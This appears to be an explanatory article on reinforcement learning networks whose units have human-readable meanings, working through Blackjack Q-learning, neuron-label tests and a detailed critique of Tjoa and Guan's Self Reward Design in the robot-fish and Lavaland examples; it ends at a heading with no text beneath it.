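# Reinforcement learning networks whose neurons and layers have human-readable meanings

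## What does it mean for a unit in a reinforcement learning network to have a meaning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Such agents steer robots and play Go and chess better than any person. Most use a neural network to choose their actions, and nobody has chosen what the intermediate numbers inside that network represent. A smaller body of research is about networks whose parts have stated meanings, where one number stands for "food here" and another for "distance to the ball". Whether such a label is true, and what would count as evidence for it, depends on how these networks work. The card game Blackjack is a simple enough example to explain this from the beginning.

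### Blackjack as a reinforcement learning problem

In Blackjack, a player draws cards and tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Gymnasium, a collection of reinforcement learning test environments maintained by the Farama Foundation, includes a version of the game. The state, meaning the situation the agent faces, consists of three numbers: the player's total, the value of the dealer's visible card, and a 1 or 0 for whether the player holds a usable ace (one that can count as 11 without taking the total past 21). The agent has two actions, "hit" (take another card) and "stick" (stop taking cards). After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or an unfinished hand.

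A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Stick on 17 or more, otherwise hit" is a policy. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that follow from a given moment and usually count later ones for less. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, writes this discounted return as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

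where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a player who hits twice, sticks and wins has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, counted from the first hit. The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. A Q-value is the same quantity for a state together with a first action, such as hitting on 15 when the dealer shows a 9. An agent with accurate Q-values needs no separate policy, since it can simply take the action with the higher one.

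At the start the agent has only guesses. Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes, corrects a guess after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the guess for hitting on 15 is −0.5. The agent hits, draws a 5 and reaches 20, where its highest guess for any action is 0.7. The target is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and with η at 0.1 the old guess moves from −0.5 to about −0.39.

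### What a unit computes

Blackjack has at most 360 states, so a table could hold every Q-value. Camera images and continuous positions allow far too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. A value network takes in the state and estimates future reward, while a policy network outputs an action or action probabilities.

Both consist of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a unit might have weight 1 on the player's total, weight 0 on the other two inputs and a bias of −16. Its output is 0 for every total up to 16, then 1 at 17 and so on up to 5 at 21, so it is active exactly when the hand is 17 or more.

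Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units. Networks that process images mostly use convolution, in which a small set of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and produces a number for each position. If the agent saw the card table through a camera, a filter might give high numbers wherever there was an ace.

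Designers normally start all the weights at random and then train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the network's error. In Q-learning, the error is the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target. No term in it refers to totals of 17, aces or anything else a person might name, so any set of weights that gives good Q-values is acceptable.

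### Why training rarely gives one concept per unit

Most units in a network trained this way are hard to name. One might be active for high totals against a weak dealer card and also for low totals with an ace. Researchers call such units polysemantic and have several explanations for them, which can all be true.

The best-known explanation for why one unit can have several meanings comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, which says that a network with more features than units will make features share units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), by Shi, Li and colleagues, works through the smallest case, in which one number has to hold two independent facts, each true with probability p. The number is +1 when only the first fact holds, −1 when only the second does, and 0 when neither does. A ReLU recovers the first fact, and a ReLU on the negated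 number recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both facts hold and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each fact is true 5% of the time, the total error is 2p² = 0.005. Keeping one fact and dropping the other would give an error of 0.05, ten times as much. Sharing therefore reduces error when facts are rare, and trained toy networks do share. As a result, someone interpreting the unit sees its value change for two unrelated reasons.

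Units can mix features even when there are enough units to keep them separate. Two units could each hold one fact, or one could hold the sum of the two facts and the other their difference. This loses no information, because the next layer's weights can undo the mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a mismatch between the axes fixed by the architecture and the directions that training happens to produce. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that random starting weights can also put several features on one unit by chance, and that training then strengthens the overlap even when there are enough units for every feature. A bigger network therefore doesn't guarantee unmixed units. Units with a single meaning are rare but do exist, often in the same layer as mixed ones.

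### Three ways to get a meaning

A unit can mean "the total is 17 or more" because a person set its weights, as in the example with a bias of −16. Self Reward Design, a method by Tjoa and Guan, builds entire networks this way and then tunes them.

A unit can also start from random weights and learn the concept from labels. For each training state, the designer supplies the right answer to "is the total 17 or more?" and adds a penalty to the error for any gap between that answer and the unit's output. Gradient descent then pushes the unit to track that concept. A concept bottleneck is a layer of such units that all information must pass through before it can affect the action. Grupen points out that the list of concepts must be rich enough for the task, which is hard to arrange in complex settings.

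When nobody has chosen the units' meanings in advance, a researcher can record when each unit in the finished network is active and look for a concept that fits. This is post-hoc interpretation. Setting weights by hand and training on labels both produce networks that are interpretable by design.

Inputs, outputs and whole layers can have labels, not just hidden units. In Blackjack the inputs have names from the start, whereas an agent watching through a camera gets only pixels. The value network's two outputs are also named, as the expected returns from sticking and from hitting. Training ties each output to the return it is named for, although the estimate may be poor. A whole layer can have a stated job, such as turning pixels into a list of cards, even if no single unit in it has a label. Hidden units are the difficult case because ordinary training does not constrain what any one of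 them represents.

### Searching a trained network for concepts

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) applies such a search to two value networks, one for Blackjack and one for LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a small craft on a pad. Each network had three layers of 64 units, and the search covered the layer just before the outputs.

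The method first required a vocabulary of basic concepts. In Blackjack, every total and every dealer's card is already a separate value, so each can serve as a concept. LunarLander's positions and speeds are continuous, so Jiang and colleagues divided each into four ranges, cutting where the agent's own estimate of future reward changed most, and treated each range as a concept. A program then joined these concepts with "and", "or" and "not" into short formulas, compared the formulas with a record of when the unit was active, and kept the ten best at each round. It measured fit by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states in which the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number in which at least one of these holds, so a perfect match scores 1.

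Unit 28 of the Blackjack network matched the formula "17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with a score of 0.92. Training alone produced nearly the same detector as the hand-set weights above. In the LunarLander network, unit 19 matched "left leg touching and right leg touching" with a score of 0.984.

Unit 41 scored even higher, at 0.999, but is much less convincing. Its formula is true when the craft is high up, or moving fast to one side, or has its right leg off the ground while either turning in a certain direction or moving sideways at a speed in the third of the four ranges. Jiang and colleagues read this as a detector of "high-energy" states. But the third speed range runs from −0.34 to 0.48, which includes zero, so a craft hanging almost motionless just above the pad also satisfies the formula. Units that are nearly always on can easily get high scores. One that is active in 99 states out of 100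 scores 0.99 against a formula that is always true. There is also a selection effect, because Jiang and colleagues settled on 64 units per layer after finding that wider networks earned similar rewards but matched concepts less well.

When single units respond to a mix of things, researchers can look for cleaner directions in a layer's activity using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero at any moment. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* for a small agent that must work out which of two hidden rules assigns shapes to buckets, based on which moves are accepted or rejected. One number in the list was nonzero when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1 at the start of episodes. That move succeeded about half the time, as one would expect if the agent was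 trying out one of the two rules.

### Four tests of a label

The same checks apply no matter how a unit got its label, and passing one does not imply passing another. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about their six levels for grading claims about features, which range from a feature's presence in a layer to a full account of the computation.

The unit should be active when the concept holds and inactive otherwise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes this as activity on "all and only" the cases that the label covers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" gets a perfect score if we count only how many of the active cases fit the label, and "dog"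 does if we count only how many of the label's cases activate the unit. The Jaccard score, which penalizes both kinds of mismatch, gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". Labels found for units often do badly on this test. Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the most highly rated descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older language model GPT-2 XL. On average, the neurons were active for 64% of the test inputs that fitted the description, and only half of the inputs that activated them fitted it.

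The unit should also carry no information beyond its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit can predict its concept perfectly and still encode other things, in the worst case the entire input. The paper requires that, once the concept is known, the unit's value gives no further information about the input, or I(Z; X | C) = 0, where Z is the unit, X the input and C the concept. Any extra information is called leakage, and on/off scores like Jaccard miss it because they ignore how strongly a unit is active. The hand-set Blackjack unit fails this condition because its output runs from 1 to 5, so a later layer can read off the exact total and not just whether it is 17 or more. Subtracting the output of a second unit with a bias of −17 fixes this by making the result 1 for every total from 17 up.

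Later layers should use the unit as its label suggests. A unit can encode a concept without affecting the output, for instance if every weight leading out of it is zero. Unit 28 feeds the "stick" output with a weight of 0.37 and the "hit" output with a weight of 0.16. On a hand of 20 against a 9, its activity is 2.04, so it adds about 0.75 to the estimate for sticking and 0.33 to the estimate for hitting. A detector of good hands should favour sticking in this way. Tracing a unit's effect through the weights is much harder when several layers separate it from the action.

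Finally, changing the unit should change behaviour as its label predicts. Huang and colleagues test this by running the network on one input while overwriting a single neuron with the value it takes on another, then checking whether the output shifts as predicted. They found no evidence that the GPT-2 XL neurons passed. A failure doesn't prove the label wrong, since a second unit may carry the same concept and make up for the change. Jiang and colleagues ran a weaker test. They changed the player's total from 20 to 14, saw unit 28 become inactive and the agent switch from sticking to hitting, and took this as proof that the unit's role is causal. But a new total alters every unit that depends on the total, and an agent without unit 28 might well hit on 14. Keeping the total at 20 and overwriting only unit 28 with the value it takes at 14 would settle whether that unit causes the switch.

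## How can a policy network be written by hand, neuron by neuron?

The most direct way to give a unit a meaning is to choose its weights. In Self Reward Design (SRD), Erico Tjoa and Cuntai Guan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore do this for a whole network. A person sets the weights and biases, each for a stated reason, and the network then tunes itself using its own evaluations of its actions. The method first appeared in a preprint, *Self Reward Design with Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Tjoa and Guan, 2021), and *Scientific Reports* published a revised, longer version under the same title (Tjoa and Guan, 2023).

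Tjoa and Guan want a reader to be able to look at any single weight and find out what it is for. They accept that this takes more human work, which they see as trading design time for training time. They also write that "we do NOT claim to achieve any extraordinary performance". After reviewers of the preprint concentrated on performance, they reorganized the paper to put the design first.

The paper doesn't compare SRD's interpretability with that of other methods. Tjoa and Guan argue that no suitable measure exists, and that their networks are already the most interpretable possible because every basic unit has a meaning a person can understand. This follows only if the units mean what the designer intended, which choosing weights by hand doesn't guarantee. Their smallest example, a robot fish looking for food, is simple enough to check on paper. They also apply SRD to a robot crossing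 a grid of tiles, a simulated running cheetah and a fish auction.

### The debt to inverse reward design

The name "Self Reward Design" comes from inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) to deal with mistakes in reward functions. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground with no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize lava. A robot that optimizes her reward function as written may later drive into lava.

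Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, and not as its definition. They assume that she is more likely to write a given function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward that the robot earns there)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. One candidate might penalize lava and another might ignore it, but both lead to the same behaviour on ground without lava, so Alice's choice isn't evidence for one over the other. The robot stays uncertain about lava, so if it plans cautiously, it goes around it.

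SRD also assumes that designers make mistakes. Its network starts with imperfect hand-set weights and adjusts them to improve a score that it computes itself, the "self reward", rather than inferring what the designer might have wanted. Tjoa and Guan say that they therefore can't describe their model exactly in the terms of inverse reward design. They compare the self reward to a Q-value, since a network computes both, but SRD's target doesn't contain the environment's reward r, as the target in Q-learning does.

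### The robot fish and its two detectors

The fish has an energy level, F, which falls over time, and it dies if F reaches 0. It sees three cells in a row and always occupies the first. A cell has the value 0.5 if it contains food and 0 if it doesn't. The fish's two actions are "eat", which restores energy if there is food in its own cell, and "move", which takes it one cell forward. Food appears in every fifth cell, so the fish never sees more than one piece at a time.

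The first layer of the network has two named units, "food here" and "food there". Each computes a weighted sum of the three cells, adds a bias, and passes the result x through what Tjoa and Guan call selective activation:

s(x) = ε / (x² + ε)

where ε is a small positive number. The output is 1 when x is exactly 0 and drops towards 0 on either side, reaching one half at x = ±√ε. A ReLU unit, like the Blackjack detector for totals of 17 or more, is active for everything above a threshold. A unit with selective activation picks out one particular value of the sum. To make a detector, the designer chooses weights and a bias that bring the sum to 0 in the situation of interest.

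"Food here" has weights [1, 0, 0] and a bias of −0.5, so it looks only at the first cell. "Food there" has weights [0, 1, 1] and the same bias, so it adds up the other two. With ε = 0.01, for example, they give these values:

| View | "Food here": sum | Output | "Food there": sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No food, [0, 0, 0] | −0.5 | 0.04 | −0.5 | 0.04 |
| Food here, [0.5, 0, 0] | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.04 |
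| Food one cell ahead, [0, 0.5, 0] | −0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| Food two cells ahead, [0, 0, 0.5] | −0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| Food in both cells ahead, [0, 0.5, 0.5] | −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

(One passage in the paper prints the "food here" bias as +0.5. That must be a slip, because the sum would then be 0.5 without food and 1 with it, and the unit would never be active.)

The first four rows are the only views that can occur in the fish's world. In these rows, both labels are accurate because each unit is active only when its concept holds, and always when it does. Neither unit leaks information beyond its concept, since each has only two possible outputs. For example, "Food there" gives the same output whether the food is one cell away or two.

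In the last row, there is twice as much food ahead, yet "food there" is inactive because the sum is 0.5 instead of 0. The unit detects whether the two cells ahead add up to 0.5, which is the same as "there is food ahead" only if those cells never both contain food. The label also fails for the view [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Tjoa and Guan want "food there" to mean food ahead but not here. However, the unit's weight on the first cell is 0, so food in that cell doesn't affect it, and both units would be active. A hand-set meaning therefore depends on the designer's assumptions about the world as well as on the weights.

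### From detectors to actions

The next layer takes three numbers, "food here", "food there" and the energy level F, and computes scores for "eat" and "move". The fish takes the action with the higher score. Tjoa and Guan choose the weights so that the fish follows rules such as "eat when hungry and there is food" and avoids eating when there is none.

A simple set of weights, made up for illustration, shows how a layer can do this:

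eat = "food here" − F

move = "food there" + F

If a silent unit counts as 0, a fish with no food in its cell always moves, because its "eat" score is negative and its "move" score is positive. A fish with food in its cell scores 1 − F for eating and F for moving, so it eats if F is below 0.5 and otherwise moves. Each weight can be explained in one sentence. For example, the minus sign on F makes a well-fed fish less inclined to eat.

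These weights also show that a false label can be hard to notice. If both cells ahead had food, "food there" would be silent, but the fish would still move, as it does when it sees no food. That is the right action, so an observer would have no reason to suspect the unit. But if there were food here and in the next cell, the scores would be 1 − F and 1 + F, and even a starving fish would leave the food in its own cell.

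### The judging module

A second part of the network checks the action. Tjoa and Guan call it the prefrontal cortex, after the brain region involved in goals and decisions, and say that they borrow only the name. Its inputs are the two detectors, the energy level and the two action scores, in the order ["food here", "food there", F, eat, move]. Three units, none of which has a bias, combine them:

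| Unit | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | [1, 0, −1, 1, 0] | "food here" − F + eat |
| m₁ | [0, 1, −1, 0, 1] | "food there" − F + move |
| ex | [−1, −1, 0, 0, 1] | move − "food here" − "food there" |

According to Tjoa and Guan, e₁ becomes active when there is food and the hungry fish eats it. By the same pattern, m₁ should stand for a hungry fish moving towards food it can see, and ex (presumably "explore") for a fish moving on when it sees no food.

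The table below gives the three sums for a hungry fish with F = 0.3. To keep the numbers simple, the chosen action counts as 1, and the other action and any silent detector count as 0.

| Situation | Action | e₁ | m₁ | ex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food here | Eat | 1.7 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Food here | Move | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Food ahead | Eat | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Food ahead | Move | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| No food | Eat | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
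| No food | Move | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The sensible action gets the highest single number in each situation: 1.7 for eating food that is here, 1.7 for moving towards food ahead, and 1 for searching when there is none. But e₁ doesn't quite match its description, which requires both food and eating. The unit adds the two inputs, so either one alone makes its output positive. When the fish tries to eat where there is no food, e₁ still outputs 0.7, the largest number in that row. A bias of −1 would fix this, because the sum would then be positive only if the fish had food and ate it.

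The network next applies a softmax, which turns the three sums into positive shares that add up to 1. For a hungry fish eating food, the shares are 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06. The hyperbolic tangent of a leaky ReLU then compresses these values slightly without changing their order. A last layer converts them into two outputs, True and False. True is meant to win if any of the three units is active, and False if none is. Taken literally, the second case can't happen, because at least one of three shares that add up to 1 must be a third or more. Whether an action counts as False therefore depends on how the last layer weighs the three units.

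### What the loss rewards

Hand-set weights only have to be good enough to start with, because gradient descent then adjusts them. The network runs for eight steps and adds up its True outputs and its False outputs, which gives a pair of totals, z. The loss for the robot fish is

loss = CEL(z, argmax z)

CEL is the cross-entropy loss, the usual error measure for networks that sort things into categories. It converts the scores into probabilities and returns minus the logarithm of the correct category's probability. A person normally supplies the correct category, but here it is argmax z, whichever of True and False has the higher score. A label that a model makes for itself is called a pseudo-label.

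If d is the winner's lead over the loser, the probability of the winner is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the formula becomes

loss = log(1 + e^(−d))

The loss is 0.69 for a tie, 0.31 for a lead of 1, 0.13 for a lead of 2 and 0.02 for a lead of 4. Because the loss falls as the lead grows, every training step pushes the leading verdict further ahead. The slope is −1/(1 + e^d), where d is the lead. It is steepest at a tie, so the push is strongest when the network has the least basis for choosing between the verdicts.

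The formula has no term for food eaten, energy gained or time survived, and energy matters only as an input to the units. Swapping the labels True and False would leave the loss and all its gradients unchanged, because the formula refers only to a winner and a loser. The loss can therefore be just as low for a fish that is confidently wrong by its own standards as for one that is confidently right.

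### When tuning helps

The untrained network keeps the fish alive, but at an energy of about 0.5 the fish moves on instead of eating the food in its cell. After 12,000 training iterations, the fish eats whenever there is food, and its average energy is higher. In the illustrative network above, raising the weight that connects "food here" to "eat" from 1 to 2 would have the same effect, since the fish would then eat at any energy below 1.

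If no reward encouraged the fish to eat more, the improvement must have come from the judging module. When F is 0.5 and there is food here, eating gives e₁ a sum of 1.5, while moving gives e₁ and m₁ only 0.5 each. So the judging module already favoured eating in the situation where the action layer chose to move. As long as True has the highest score and a high e₁ contributes to it, training can lower the loss by raising the score for "eat". The designer had written a better rule into the judging module than into the action layer, and training brought the two closer together. Average energy rose because the judging module's rule happened to be good for keeping energy up.

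### When tuning would entrench an error

The same loss would make behaviour worse if the verdicts were bad from the start. Given the partial credit from e₁, the weights could conceivably make True win for a fish that keeps trying to eat where there is no food, and training would then strengthen that habit. If False were ahead over the eight steps, training would push the network towards behaviour that produces a clearer False. If gradient descent can also change the judging module's weights, the loss can fall without any change in behaviour, because the same actions can come to produce a stronger verdict.

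SRD's self-reward loss makes the fish's network more certain of its judgments everywhere, including in situations where the designer's assumptions are false. Inverse reward design, the idea that inspired this loss, instead makes a robot less certain in situations that the designer never considered.

Research on language models gives an idea of how often this kind of training corrects mistakes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied models that learn from rewards based on their own outputs. In one version, the model answers a maths problem many times and gets a reward whenever it produces its most common answer. If that answer has probability p, the best response to the reward raises it to

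p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β now sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would go to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same and each step increases its share. The proof doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

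They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, right or wrong. Two of the other three answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong. When they trained on a large set of problems with the majority-vote reward, accuracy at first kept up with training on the true answers. It later fell while the reward kept rising, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. He and colleagues found that very small training sets avoid this collapse. The robot fish, which didn't collapse in 12,000 iterations, has only four possible views and two actions, and its hand-set weights could already keep it alive.

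## Does neuron-by-neuron design work for navigation and robot control?

Besides the robot fish, Tjoa and Guan applied Self Reward Design to a robot that crosses a map of tiles and to a simulated cheetah with six joints. Both hand-set networks could do their task before any training. Training then improved 13 of the 16 navigation networks in the main results and made the other three worse. Its effect on the cheetah was unclear.

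### How the lavaland robot scores a map

Lavaland is a grid of coloured tiles that Tjoa and Guan took from inverse reward design. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and succeeds if it reaches the yellow target tile within 36 steps. As in the example of Alice, the robot should prefer dirt (brown) to grass (green), and lava (red) is a hazard that the designer forgot, so the network has no detector for it.

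The robot sees the whole map at once. For each of the three known tile types (target, dirt and grass), a unit at every position compares the tile's colour with the stored colour by averaging the squared differences in red, green and blue. The selective activation function, also used in the fish's detectors, turns this average into an output that is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the colours diverge. This produces one map per tile type, with high values where that type appears. A fourth map marks the robot's starting tile.

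A mark on the target's tile gives no direction to a robot several tiles away, so the network spreads each map outwards with a stack of five filters. Each filter is a 3×3 square of weights, with 1 in the centre and 0.1 in the other eight places, followed by a hyperbolic tangent that keeps the numbers between −1 and 1. The first filter turns a lone 1 into 0.76 and raises its eight neighbours from 0 to 0.10. The second carries about 0.03 to a tile two places away in a straight line, and the fifth produces a very small value five tiles out. After all five filters, scores on nearby tiles rise towards the target.

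The designer multiplies each map by a fixed preference, by default 2 for the target, 0.2 for dirt and −0.8 for grass. The dirt and grass maps also depend on the positions of the target and the start. This is meant to let grass near the target score higher than dirt elsewhere. Adding the weighted maps gives each tile a single score.

The designer sets the stored colours and the preferences, and training can change only the filter weights. There are four stacks of five filters with nine weights each, which makes 4 × 5 × 9 = 180 weights. This matches the total that Tjoa and Guan give, so that total includes no biases.

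### From scores to a route

Before planning, the network finds v₀, the largest absolute score on the map. It gives the target tile a score of v₀ and the starting tile −v₀. At each step, the robot compares the neighbouring tiles, keeps the two with the highest scores, and picks the better one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. Tjoa and Guan include this randomness to encourage exploration. To stop the robot from going back and forth, the network also changes the score of each tile that the robot leaves. (The paper prints the new score as 0.9v₀, but only a negative number would have this effect.)

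The robot plans four routes in this way, scores each by the average of its tiles, and follows the one with the highest score. Planning several routes helps because the choice of tiles is partly random. On a ten-step route, a single plan has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of never taking the second-best tile, while the chance that at least one of four plans avoids it is 82%.

All four plans also serve as training data. The loss is the sum over the plans of

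(1 − tanh(N[plan score]))²

where N scales the score to a size of 1. If N scales each plan separately, every plan with a positive score contributes (1 − 0.76)² = 0.06, however good or bad the route is. Training can still change the weights, because the gradient treats the scaling factor as a constant and always points towards a higher score. Tjoa and Guan describe this as the robot always undervaluing its plans relative to an ideal score of 1.

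Like the fish's self-reward loss, the formula uses no external evaluation, so reaching the target counts only through that tile's high score. The network can raise a plan's score by choosing better tiles or by enlarging the filter weights that score them. The weights in the target stack tended to grow during training, as one would expect from a constant push towards higher scores.

### The "unknown" unit

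The network recognizes lava by a process of elimination. At each position it adds up the outputs of the three colour units and computes

unknown = 1 if 1 − (target + dirt + grass) > 0.0001, otherwise 0

The table below shows how this works for a grass tile and a lava tile. The colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, are made up for illustration: (0, 0.5, 0) for grass, (0.6, 0.3, 0) for dirt, (1, 1, 0) for the target and (1, 0, 0) for lava. The constant ε in the selective activation is 0.01, as in the fish example.

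| Tile | Target unit | Dirt unit | Grass unit | 1 − sum | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.054 | 0.360 | 1 | −0.414 | 0 |
| Lava | 0.083 | 0.590 | 0.054 | 0.273 | 1 |

On any known tile, one unit gives exactly 1 and the others can only add to it, so "unknown" stays at 0. On lava, no unit matches fully, and the partial matches add up to less than 1.

Partial matches can add up to 1 for other colours, though. An olive tile halfway between the dirt and grass colours would give 0.9 on both units. The sum would be above 1.8, so the network would treat the tile as known, although the designer never planned for it. With ε at 0.001, the sum would stay below 1 and the network would flag the olive tile, but it would also flag a grass tile that was 0.1 too bright in each channel. Neither mistake can happen in Lavaland, which has only exact colours, but a robot with a camera would face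 both.

The label "unknown" is also too broad, because the unit detects only colours that the colour units don't match. A pit that looked like dirt would count as dirt, and a harmless paved path in a new colour would count as a hazard. Inverse reward design doesn't depend on whether something looks new, but SRD's check needs only one line of arithmetic.

An unknown tile gets a score of −u × v₀ in place of its ordinary one, where u is the strength of avoidance. Tjoa and Guan set u to 2. Since v₀ is the largest absolute score on the map, −2v₀ is lower than any other tile's score, and the robot normally has two better neighbours to choose from. If only one neighbour is safe, the two best options include a lava tile, and the robot picks it one time in ten. A single lava tile is enough to cause this in a corner of the map, where the robot has only two neighbours.

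Tjoa and Guan tested avoidance on maps where a random 10% of the tiles were lava. With u at 2, they describe the number of lava tiles crossed as "nearly zero", and the one-in-ten choice may be why it isn't exactly zero. With u at 0, the robot crossed lava "without much regards". They present both results as cumulative histograms and don't give counts or rates in the text. The comparison may somewhat overstate how well avoidance works, because the robot with u at 0 may not be indifferent to lava. It gives a lava tile a score of 0, which is better than any negative score, so it may choose lava over grass.

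### Success rates before and after training

For each experiment, Tjoa and Guan generated 4,096 random maps for training and another 4,096 for testing. One pass through the training maps took less than half an hour without a graphics processor. They ran each setting four times and measured the share of test maps on which the robot reached the target. The preference for the target was 2 in the standard setting and 10 in the other three.

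| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no lava | 0.767, 0.765, 0.763, 0.760 | 0.856, 0.845, 0.817, 0.868 |
| Stronger pull to target, no lava | 0.862, 0.871, 0.874, 0.863 | 0.941, 0.589, 0.930, 0.422 |
| Lava, avoidance on | 0.826, 0.821, 0.819, 0.823 | 0.893, 0.893, 0.837, 0.762 |
| Lava, avoidance off | 0.841, 0.850, 0.844, 0.835 | 0.884, 0.909, 0.868, 0.907 |

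Most of the robot's success comes from the hand-set weights. An untrained robot reaches the target on about three maps in four, and training adds between 5 and 11 percentage points in the standard setting. Changing one hand-set number, the preference for the target, raises the untrained success rate to about 87%, roughly the level of the best trained network in the standard setting.

With the stronger pull, however, training became unreliable. Two networks rose to 0.93 and 0.94, but the other two fell to 0.59 and 0.42, and the average fell from 0.87 to 0.72. One of the four networks with lava avoidance also got worse. Tjoa and Guan mark all three as failures and note that the higher preference seems to make training less stable, though they don't know why. They repeated every setting in three more trials of four runs each and describe the first trial as generally representative, but four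 runs are too few to say how often training fails.

A run counts as a success if the robot reaches its destination, even if it crosses lava on the way. This explains how the robots without lava avoidance could have higher success rates (0.84 against 0.82 before training), since avoiding lava sometimes requires a detour or leaves the robot with no way through. For a robot that must always avoid lava, the lava count matters more than the success rate.

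Tjoa and Guan call about 90% a high performance "given 10% randomness", but the two figures aren't directly connected. The 10% applies to each step, and a second-best step usually leads only to a detour, which the robot may still have time for within the 36-step limit. Tests without the randomness would show how much of the shortfall it causes. Tjoa and Guan concede that a powerful deep reinforcement learning agent would probably solve the problem perfectly. So would an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, since the robot sees the whole map and the penalties for the known tiles are fixed. Lavaland therefore shows that a designer can build a working navigation network from parts with stated purposes, but it doesn't show that such a network is a good way to navigate.

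### When a failed network looks normal

If every weight has a stated purpose, a person should be able to read the weights and notice when something has gone wrong. The failed lavaland networks test this directly, with discouraging results. Tjoa and Guan plotted all 180 weights of several networks, and described the one that fell from 0.871 to 0.589 as having "standard-looking weights".

In the standard setting, some networks ended up with negative weights in the grass filters and others with only positive weights in different patterns, but they reached the target about equally often. Tjoa and Guan first suspected that the weaker pull to the target caused the negative weights, but the other runs didn't support this, and they write that "there is no definite conclusion that can be drawn". Whether the weights look unusual is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a network has a fault.

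A likely reason is that a filter's purpose describes what it does on its own, while the robot's route depends on how all the scores compare. The robot ranks neighbouring tiles, so a small change in two stacks can reverse the order of two tiles and send the robot in another direction. It then ranks a new set of neighbours, and the effects build up over up to 36 steps. Nobody could see these effects from a plot of 180 coloured squares. Running the network on test maps and comparing its score maps before and after training would be more informative. The score maps are also readable, which is an advantage of the design, but reading them is different from checking each weight.

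Tjoa and Guan regard the weights as still interpretable after training because the centre of each filter remains its most prominent value. But that shape alone doesn't determine what a filter does. If all nine weights of one filter changed sign, the centre would still stand out, but the stack would turn a preference into an aversion. The colour units, however, detect the same colours before and after training because they contain nothing that training can change.

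Tjoa and Guan offer an intuition, which they say they have not proved, for why the trained weights stay so close to the hand-set ones. They suggest that a design that already works has a lower loss than a random network, so it probably starts near a local minimum, a point from which any small change makes the loss worse. A short period of training would then move the weights only slightly.

A simpler explanation is that the training might have been too brief and its steps too small to move the weights much, wherever they started. The networks trained for a single pass with a learning rate of 0.0001, which sets how far the weights move in each step. To separate the two explanations, one could train the hand-set networks for much longer, or train random ones for the same short time. If the hand-set weights drifted away with longer training, or if random weights moved just as little, the local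 minimum would not be needed to explain the result.

The failures also count against the more reassuring reading of Tjoa and Guan's idea, that a network will still do what the designer wanted if its weights stay near the designer's. Even if the hand-set weights lie near a minimum, it is a minimum of the self-reward loss, which measures the robot's own scores and not whether the robot arrives. The network that fell to 0.589 may well have moved closer to that minimum.

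### Building a running cheetah in stages

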